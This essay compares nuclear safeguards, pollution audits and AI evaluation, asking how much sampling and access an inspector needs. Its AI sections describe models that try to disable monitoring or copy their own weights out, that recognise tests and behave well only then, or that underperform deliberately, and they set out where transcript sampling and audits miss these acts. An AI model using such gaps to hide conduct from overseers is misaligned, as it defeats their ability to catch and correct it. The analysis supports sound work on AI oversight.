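
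A thief who takes less plutonium than the plant's margin of measurement error does not have to falsify any container. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for). Random checks of containers cannot expose it, because each container holds what its label says. The operator can also hide a loss by overstating how much plutonium went out with the waste. According to the IAEA's glossary, detection is unlikely when a plant is very large or its measurements are poor.

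### Monthly balances, seals and cameras

Inspectors can narrow the margin by balancing the material accounts more often. If the same plant balanced its accounts every month, it would handle about 667 kg between balances, and a 1% error would be under 7 kg. With the same false alarm and detection rates, inspectors could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg. This figure is optimistic because it ignores the difficulty of measuring what is still inside the machinery at the end of each month.

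Twelve tests a year also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a plant that has diverted nothing has a 46% chance of at least one during the year. Reducing that yearly chance to 5% raises the smallest sudden loss the tests can reliably detect to about 28 kg, which is still far below 263 kg.

More frequent balances help less against a thief who takes 700 g a month. Adding up the monthly results helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel out. The uncertainty over a year would then be about 23 kg, and the inspector could reliably detect a total loss of 76 kg. But if the same scale reads 1% high every month, the errors accumulate and the uncertainty is again 80 kg. Only a better scale, or an independent standard to check it against, would fix that.

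A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last inspection. If no one has, the inspector does not have to measure its contents again. Some seals record every opening and closing electronically. Cameras and radiation monitors cover routes by which plutonium could leave, and a thief would have to get past them even when taking too little to affect the annual balance.

A camera's detection probability is much harder to estimate than a sampling plan's, because the camera's value depends on whether the thief knows a route it does not cover. A seal can also break for innocent reasons. Under the IAEA's rule, only verifying the material itself can ultimately settle whether any is missing. In a large plant with plutonium spread through tanks and pipes, the inspector can then face the same measurement uncertainty that the seals and cameras were supposed to compensate for.

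Critics think the remaining gap is too wide. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014), a press release from the University of Texas at Austin, said the agency still could not confidently detect the removal of enough material for many bombs in time to stop someone from making one. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* credits Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with setting out this problem in 1990.

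The critics' point about time is at least as serious as their point about quantity. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA estimated that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, and pure plutonium compounds in 1 to 3 weeks. It aimed to detect a sudden diversion of such material within one month. The state would still have to transport the material and assemble the weapon, but an inspection that met the goal could come after the components were finished.

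In 2004, the IAEA's advisory group nevertheless judged the agency's inspection criteria "basically sound" and wanted integrated safeguards used more widely. These let the agency relax some routine checks at declared plants once it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The reasoning is that stolen plutonium is of little use without somewhere to turn it into a weapon. A state would have to complete several steps, and inspectors could catch it at any of them.

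The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center warned the agency not to pursue this approach at the expense of basic accounting. The two sides mainly disagree about whether evidence that a state has no secret workshop is strong enough to make up for weak evidence about the plutonium. That depends on how well the agency can find undeclared sites. If it does this poorly, the defenders' argument fails at the plants where the margin of error is largest. But the critics' figures describe what the plant's accounts can detect, not the chance of getting away with a diversion.

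### No breach in 1,000 transcripts

Inspectors in other fields face the same limits. NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, advises inspectors that sampling can show, with a stated degree of confidence, that infestation is below some level, but can never prove a pest absent.

The same reasoning applies to an AI evaluator who reads 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts of a model's work and finds no breach, such as an attempt to disable monitoring. If the true breach rate is r, the chance of drawing 1,000 clean transcripts is (1 − r)^1000, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of transcripts gives approximately the same limit.

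The 95% confidence figure means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than 5% of such samples would come back clean. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.3%, because that chance also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before testing.

A ceiling of 0.3% may still be alarming. If a company's model produces ten million transcripts a month, up to 30,000 of them could contain a breach. To lower the ceiling to one in a million, the evaluator would have to read about three million transcripts without finding a breach.

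Nuclear inspectors have several chances to catch a violation, while AI evaluators often have only one. In the plutonium store, a state had to falsify eight containers to get enough for a bomb, and the inspector needed to find only one of them. But a model that copies its own files to an outside server may need to do so only once. If one transcript in ten million records such an act (d = 1) and the evaluator accepts a 10% chance of missing it, the sampling formula requires checking 90% of the transcripts, or nine million. Random sampling therefore works well for estimating how often a model misbehaves, but very poorly for ruling out a single disaster. AI also has no agreed equivalent of the significant quantity, so evaluators have no standard for how many breaches of a given kind are too many.

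Even the 0.3% ceiling holds only if the draw is random, the reader recognises a breach and the record is genuine.

Suppose a tenth of the model's work consists of long programming tasks, 5% of those tasks involve a breach, and none of its other work does. The overall breach rate is then 0.5%. If the company supplies transcripts only from its chat service, the evaluator will find no breaches and report a ceiling of 0.3%. Reading more chats will lower that ceiling and make it more misleading. An evaluator with access to all the transcripts can make the same mistake by picking ones that look typical. The IAEA tells its inspectors to select items with random numbers, "not by haphazard or subjective means".

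A sample can also contain less information than its size suggests. If the 1,000 transcripts come from 50 long tasks, 20 from each, and a model that misbehaves does so throughout a task, the evaluator has in effect made only 50 observations, and the ceiling rises to about 6%.

Readers also miss some of the breaches they see. If they recognise half, the ceiling doubles to 0.6%, and if they recognise a tenth, it rises to 3%. An evaluator can measure how many they catch by planting known breaches among the transcripts, much as the OPCW's laboratory adds positive controls to its samples. If readers find 18 of 20 planted breaches, the evaluator can be reasonably confident that they catch at least 72%, which raises the ceiling to about 0.4%. But the planted breaches will resemble ones the evaluator has already thought of, so this rate may not hold for other kinds. An evaluator that uses another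 AI model as the reader can afford to check millions of transcripts, but checking more of them does not help with a kind of breach that the model consistently overlooks.

A false record is the worst problem, because no sample size can compensate for it. If somebody deletes every transcript that contains a breach before the evaluator draws a sample, the evaluator could read all the remaining transcripts and find no breaches. Nuclear inspectors can measure the plutonium in a container instead of trusting the label, but an AI evaluator who has only the company's logs has no equivalent check.

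To make tampering harder, the evaluator can have the company submit a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete log before telling it which transcripts to produce. Any later change to the log would change the fingerprint. This does not help if the company had already altered the log or never recorded the breach, or if the model recognised a test and behaved well during it.

### An opponent who adapts

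An ordinary statistical test assumes that errors do not depend on where the inspector is looking. But a state hiding plutonium, or a company hiding an embarrassing result, will choose the place the inspector is least likely to check. Mathematicians call this an inspection game. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, look for inspection schemes that would persuade a party to comply even when it has a motive to cheat. The IAEA has used this kind of analysis for decades, and its statistical manual, IAEA (1982), includes results from game theory in its guidance on sample sizes.

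Random inspections are harder to evade than predictable ones. If an inspector can visit only one of two sites and always picks the larger, a cheat will use the smaller one and never get caught. If the inspector tosses a coin, the cheat faces a 50% chance of being inspected at either site. An AI company could similarly evade an evaluator who always visits in the week before a model's release, or who always reads the same kind of transcript.

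An inspector can sometimes deter cheating without a high chance of detecting it. Suppose a cheat gains G from an undetected breach and loses L if caught. On average, cheating leaves it worse off if the chance of detection is above G / (G + L). If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is 20%, the same as the IAEA's low verification level. Deterring a government that badly wants a bomb and expects only mild penalties would take a much higher chance of detection.

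Timing makes the problem harder, because the cheat can see which inspections have already happened. von Stengel (2014) generalises a game by Melvin Dresher in which an inspector must spread a number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The simplest version has one inspection and two periods. Suppose the cheat gains 1 from an undetected breach, loses 1 if caught and gets 0 for complying. If the inspector comes in the first period, the cheat knows that a breach in the second will go undetected.

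A coin toss is therefore no longer the best choice. If the inspector comes in the first period half the time, a cheat who breaches immediately gains nothing on average. A cheat who waits gains 1 if the inspection is already over and complies otherwise, so it gains one half on average. The inspector does better to come in the first period only a third of the time, because the cheat then gains only one third on average, whether it breaches immediately or waits. In a more general version of the game, von Stengel found that an inspector who commits to the right random strategy can induce compliance, but only while it has inspections left.

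If an evaluator's contract allows two visits a year to an AI company, the company knows after the second visit that there won't be another that year. A contract that gave each month an independent one-in-six chance of a visit would work better. The average would still be two visits a year, but the company could never rule out a visit the next month.

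## How much access does a sound conclusion need?

Random sampling needs a list to sample from. An inspector can calculate how many of a store's 200 listed containers to check, but that calculation does not cover a 201st container in an undisclosed building. Before 1991 the IAEA worked mostly from lists that governments gave it, and Iraq built a nuclear weapons programme that was not on its list.

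Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq about twice a year under a 1972 agreement. At Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, they compared the fuel for the research reactors with Iraq's records and found that the fuel was there. But Iraq was also developing calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with large magnets, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that routine inspections did not cover. It was building an industrial plant for them at Tarmiya, north of the capital. After the war, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go almost anywhere in the country, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying calutrons away.

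A declaration is correct if everything on it exists and is as described, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The IAEA had good evidence that Iraq's declaration of its reactor fuel was correct and almost none that it was complete, but people could easily take the clean inspections as reassurance about Iraq as a whole. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began planning to extract highly enriched uranium for a bomb from even the fuel it had declared, and the air war interrupted the work.

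Iraq's agreement covered all its nuclear material, declared or not, and the IAEA could ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site. But it had to know which site to ask about, and this was a bigger obstacle than any limit on its legal powers.

### Looking beyond the list

In North Korea, inspectors worked out that a declaration was incomplete by studying the material it listed. The government told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the plant. Separation removes americium from plutonium, and more builds up as one form of the plutonium slowly decays, so the amount present shows when the separation took place. The samples pointed to several operations between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste it had supposedly come from.

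The agency could now say that the declaration was wrong, but not whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. It suspected that two undeclared sites held waste that would settle the question. In February 1993 it demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

South Africa's government, by contrast, wanted inspectors to believe it. It had secretly built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, and President F. W. de Klerk disclosed them in March 1993. The government invited inspectors to go wherever they liked. They went through the enrichment plant's operating records and compared the amount of uranium-235 that had gone in with the amounts in the product and waste. The agency reported that year that it had found no sign that South Africa's declaration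 was incomplete. Even with the government's cooperation and the plant's records, it did not conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

Under the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's Board approved in May 1997, a state must declare much more than its nuclear material, including its uranium mines, the factories that make centrifuge parts, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and can wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium or plutonium. A secret programme needs ore, machinery and staff, and inspectors may find evidence of any of these that contradicts the state's declaration.

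With a protocol in force, Iraq would have had to describe the buildings at Tuwaitha or lie about them, and inspectors could have entered one of them at short notice. Tarmiya would have been harder to find, because Iraq had declared nothing there.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its Board, the agency cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material or activities until Iran applies the protocol again. So four years before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA had already lost its basis for judging whether Iran's declaration was complete. Since the bombing, it has also been unable to confirm that most of the declaration is correct.

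IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors were back at many of the Iranian facilities that the attacks had spared. New American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 stopped inspections again, and since then inspectors have returned only to the nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

The agency can still estimate what Iran had on 13 June 2025, the day the first attacks began. Its estimate is 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 of the IAEA's significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that this would be enough for 10 weapons if Iran enriched it further.

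In its report of 13 November 2026, as described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency could not give the location or condition of the 440.9 kg, or the whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. It is therefore "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. It also does not know whether Iran is still enriching uranium, how many centrifuges Iran has, or exactly where one declared enrichment plant at Isfahan is. Inspectors had planned to visit that plant on the day the bombing started, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

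Satellite images fill a little of the gap. They are reasonable evidence about roofs and roads, but very poor evidence about cylinders of uranium gas under a mountain. The IAEA has seen vehicles at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored its most enriched uranium, and activity at the bombed enrichment plants. But WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* quotes the agency as saying it cannot confirm "the nature and the purpose" of the activity at the plants without going there. In October 2026 the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said there were no indications that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

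Renewed access would let inspectors recover some of the knowledge they lost. If they returned and measured all the missing uranium, they could largely settle whether Iran had diverted it. Centrifuges would be harder to account for. Since February 2021, inspectors have not been inside the workshops that make and assemble them, so even if they counted every machine Iran showed them, they would have no reliable total to compare the count with.

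### What each kind of access to an AI company can support

An AI company's account of itself can also be correct but incomplete. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company maintains many models at once, including research versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could establish that the best-known model is well controlled and never learn of a riskier one, a problem they call "portfolio blindness".

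The access an evaluator needs to a single model depends on whether the claim is that the model can do something or that it cannot. If the model produces a working cyberattack when asked, the evaluator can conclude that it is able to without seeing its internals. A claim that the model cannot do something is much harder to support, because the evaluator may have asked badly, run out of time, or tested a version that the company had trained to refuse.

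*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to the model into three grades. With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and reads the answers. This access can include the model's written reasoning and versions of the model without the usual refusals and filters, which help the evaluator tell a model that won't do a task from one that can't. An evaluator who can test only the commercial product, before or after release, cannot reliably tell the difference.

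Grey-box access exposes some of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a dangerous answer is four tokens long and the model gives each of them a probability of 10%. It will produce that answer on average once in 10,000 attempts, so an evaluator who sends 1,000 queries has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can read the probabilities can multiply them to calculate that rate directly. This works only for wordings the evaluator thinks to check, and a model can usually express the same dangerous idea in many ways.

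Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples the evaluator chooses. If a model repeatedly fails at a task but succeeds after a small amount of this training, it probably had the skill already, or was close enough that a customer or someone who stole the model could bring it out.

White-box access gives evaluators everything, including the numerical activity inside the model as it runs. They can search that activity for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, or alter it to see how the model's behavior changes. Charnock and colleagues think this level of access gives the most accurate results. But the supporting experiments used models that anyone could download, and as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a leading company's closed model.

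Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access leads evaluators to miss capabilities, because they cannot try enough approaches, and also to overestimate them, because they cannot repeat tests or see the context. An evaluator with only a week may not discover that a model failed a task because a tool was broken, or that it succeeded because the answer was in its training data. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025.

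This account is plausible, but it rests more on argument than on measurement. Nobody has given matched teams different degrees of access to the same closed model and counted each team's errors. A company could model that experiment on Anthropic's 2025 exercise with a hidden objective.

Checking other claims requires access to the company rather than the model. Training data can show whether a model has already seen the test questions or material on, say, dangerous pathogens. Internal test reports let an evaluator check whether the company published only its best results. A written policy is evidence that a rule exists, but to find out whether anyone follows it, an auditor needs the record of an actual decision, such as the approval of a release, and conversations with the people involved. Staff can also mention things that no document contains, although they may be less frank if a manager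 is in the room.

The claim that a company has no other dangerous model is the hardest to support, and the best evidence for it may be a record of what the company's chips were doing. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting, and it resembles the balance of material at a plutonium plant. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its declared work accounts for 98% of them, the other 1.44 million are equivalent to 2,000 chips running all month, enough to retrain an existing model for a new purpose several times over. The gap could also come from idle time or bad bookkeeping. The method fails completely if the company has a data centre that the auditor doesn't know about, the same problem as at Tarmiya.

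### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit of an AI company.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some filters off; a little internal information | Most of what the company says about itself | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
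| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training logs; computing and decision records; staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its own procedure for this release |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full; any record or decision; all relevant staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
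| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the chips themselves; unannounced visits; several separate audit teams | That nobody has a wholly new method of evasion or has broken long-studied cryptography | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

The fourth column of the table matters more than the third. An AAL-1 audit can expose a dangerous capability that standard tests bring out, but it cannot detect intentional concealment. An AAL-2 audit can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but would probably miss a well-organised fraud. AAL-3 is the first level at which auditors expect to find most deliberate concealment, and even then Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical reader would not rely on the result when the stakes were very high. They compare AAL-4 to verifying an arms treaty, and think the United States and China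 might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice and thought AAL-2 was achievable by the middle of the year with some investment. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but tentatively expected them to become achievable in early and late 2027 respectively if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. With "very high uncertainty", they estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a leading AI company, so cost is unlikely to be its real objection to an audit.

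The levels are most useful for making an auditor state its assumptions. They are less useful as a measure of reliability, because they rank audits by time and access and attach no detection probability to any level. The IAEA can say that checking 50 containers gives a 90% chance of finding a theft, but no one yet knows how many hidden faults an AAL-2 audit would find that an AAL-1 audit would miss. Some of the paper's many contributors also work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit if deep audits became normal. This doesn't refute the argument for access, but it strengthens the case for running the experiment.

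### The case against letting inspectors in

The most serious objection to giving evaluators access is that someone could copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's safeguards. An evaluator can also do damage without copying the weights. Researchers have worked out details of a model's internal design from the probabilities it outputs, and a list of successful ways around a company's filters would show attackers how to get past them. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

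Iran makes a harsher version of the same complaint, accusing the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. When the US State Department offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran said the money could tempt inspectors into spying, and Grossi replied that they would try to protect confidential information, according to The Business Times. An inspected party can have good reason to fear what an inspector knows, even if it is not hiding a breach.

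Arms control addresses this through managed access, which lets the inspected party protect particular secrets while still giving the inspector what the question requires. The Additional Protocol lets a state restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, but not in ways that prevent them from giving credible assurance about undeclared activity. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection, which another government can demand at short notice, may cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to testing for banned chemicals. It may also let inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of opening them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. These rules are sensible, but they have had little testing against a state with something to hide, because no government requested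 a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

AI companies could do much the same. An evaluator can run white-box tests through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. It can read sensitive documents in a room at the company's offices, with an escort and no way to take copies. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically and a log of every file an evaluator opens. They think the leading companies could already give evaluators fine-tuning access, token probabilities and detailed accounts of the companies' own tests, with little risk to security.

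Another method is to show the most sensitive material only to a small cleared team. Companies planning a merger do this while they are still competitors. A few people see the other side's prices and customers, and take no part in decisions where that knowledge would give them an advantage. In an audit, the rest of the team must then accept their colleagues' account of what they read, which makes the finding harder to defend. At least two people should therefore read the material independently, and a body that oversees the auditor should be able to see it too.

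Under managed access, if an evaluator works on the company's computers, the company may be able to watch the tests and train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want testing environments that hide the model's secrets from the evaluator and the tests from the company. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software for this from a group called OpenMined, using chips with a sealed processing area. The trials covered only small systems not in commercial use.

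### When the answer is no

An inspector's report should list whatever the inspector could not examine as a scope limitation. Company auditors have settled rules for this. If the missing evidence could hide a material error in one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the rest and names the exception. If the missing evidence could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor disclaims an opinion. Similarly, an AI evaluator who could not see the training data might report how the model behaved but decline to say whether the model had memorised the tests.

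Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite accounting standards as precedent. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, because a financial auditor who cannot get the evidence gives a qualified opinion or declines to give one, and gives an adverse opinion only after finding that the accounts are materially wrong.

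A refusal of access should count more heavily against the inspected party when innocent parties rarely refuse. Suppose the chance of a breach is 20%, and a party in breach refuses access 80% of the time. If innocent parties refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of a breach to 67%. If they refuse 70% of the time, a refusal raises that chance only to 22%.

Governments disagree about who is to blame for the disruption to inspections in Iran. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. A country under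 threat of more bombing has an innocent reason to keep its uranium's location secret. Its refusal is therefore weaker evidence of diversion than it would be in peacetime, but inspectors still know just as little about where the uranium is.

An AI company has fewer excuses for refusing access, particularly if the evaluator has offered to protect its secrets. A company is prudent to refuse to send its weights to an outsider's computer. But if it also refuses a supervised reading room, a temporary account and a team of two, most innocent explanations no longer apply, and readers can reasonably question the rest.

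## Does it matter who chooses and pays the inspector?

A company that decides how much an evaluator may see usually also chooses the evaluator, and often pays for the evaluation. The best evidence on whether this distorts findings comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories likely to cause heavy pollution to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, and the court saw the conflict of interest and added safeguards. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

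The safeguards failed. Three visits a year and the laboratory work cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800) at a typical textile plant, but factories reported paying auditors an average of 24,000. Both auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were presumably reporting measurements they had never taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. The sample was all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit from a private firm. In 2009 and 2010, about half of them kept the existing arrangement. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other 233, and the plant had to accept that auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000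 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.

Staff from engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these backchecks. Duflo and colleagues paid the most accurate half 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

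### Readings just under the limit

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also backchecked a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. The backchecks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

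The audit readings bunched just under the limit, but the backchecks did not. Both would have bunched there if the cause were innocent, such as plants cleaning their smoke only as much as the law requires, or an accommodating regulator having set the limit where most plants already were.

A regulator could learn almost nothing from a clean report by one of these auditors. Of every 100 plants, 59 were over the limit, but auditors reported only 7 as over it. At least 52 of the 93 plants with clean reports, or 56%, were therefore over the limit, compared with 59% of all plants.

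The results for all eight air and water pollutants in the comparison were less extreme, but the pattern was the same.

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| The researchers, from a central pool | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and most of those that remained were in the water readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly where the plant had not hired them, so the reform probably did not work by attracting more honest people.

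About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Water pollution was clearly lower (by 0.30), but the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average difference, which shrinks to 0.11 when the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations.

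The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The worst polluters cut back most but often stayed over the limit, which makes sense because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above it. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, says plants reduced air and water pollution by 28%. It attributes the fall mainly to the highest-polluting plants, but does not mention that the result for air pollution alone was not statistically significant.

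In a parallel experiment, retired staff of the regulator doubled the number of government inspections from two to four per plant each year. They cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in Duflo and colleagues' preliminary results. The economists attribute this to the several steps that still separate an inspection from a penalty.

### Choosing, paying and rechecking

The experiment cannot show which reforms produced the results, because the researchers introduced them together. There is some indirect evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect, since the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began, with no such jump elsewhere. Some other change at those plants might have caused the jump, but it is hard to think of one that happened at the same time.

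Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep choosing lenient ones. If a regulator assigned auditors but nobody rechecked their work, a plant could pay the auditor on the side. An auditor whose fee does not cover the cost of sampling has a reason to invent the results, whoever pays the fee.

This suggests that the source of the money matters less than whether the inspected party can use it to get a more favorable report. Gujarat's later policy fits this reading. According to 3ie, which funded part of the research, the pollution board approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither they nor the regulator's staff can influence the match. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts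 reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require somebody to double-check the auditors' work. J-PAL's summary, last updated in 2022, still described the scheme as state policy, so the state seems to have kept the rules, though this does not prove that auditors still report truthfully.

India adopted national rules for environmental audits in 2025. The rules provide for random selection of auditors and bar them from projects where they have financial, family or consulting ties, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that comes from how auditors are paid.

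The Indian policy blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are more honest than ones the factory picks, and called the old system a "very bad, even disingenuous, baseline". The criticism is fair about the size of the effect. Almost any reform would look good compared with a market where auditors sold reports for less than the cost of sampling, so an 80% improvement there can't be used to predict the effect on auditors who do real work. But the blogger also credited the trial with building the momentum to overcome resistance inside the regulator, where officials had probably discussed the same reform many times.

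Nuclear inspection shows that who chooses the inspector can matter even when the inspected party has little control over the money. Member states fund the IAEA through compulsory contributions, so Iran cannot pay an inspector more for a favorable report. But a state may reject individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced ones.

### Customers who want a pass

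Car owners in New York State choose where to have their exhaust tested. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Competition usually improves a service for its buyers, but these buyers want a certificate, whereas the people who breathe the air want an accurate test.

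*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 inspections of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the brand did. They also reported fewer when someone on the audit team had audited the factory before. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a factory may fix the violations found on the first visit. The study's statistical controls reduce these problems but don't remove them.

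Credit ratings allow a more direct comparison, because two agencies often rate the same company. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues cite, compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### Arthur Andersen's good name

The usual reply is that an auditor with many clients will not risk its reputation for one of them. DeAngelo made this argument in the 1981 paper that defined audit quality. An auditor caught going easy on one client may lose the others, so a large firm risks more than a small one.

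This logic did not hold for Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, together about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion. That was a poor reason to risk the firm, but in February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Enron also mattered far more to the Houston partners who ran the account than to the firm as a whole. They stood to gain from keeping it, while the damage from a scandal would fall on everyone at the firm.

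Andersen did suffer for the damage to its reputation. Clients left within months, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business. Andersen's collapse probably frightened other auditors, but it did not help Enron's shareholders.

*What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), another paper by the same four economists, found that some auditors in Gujarat did accurate work even under the old system, and that their clients received fewer costly penalties. The economists suggest that plants were paying for a trusted name to keep the regulator away. If so, reputation supports a few good auditors but does little to improve the rest.

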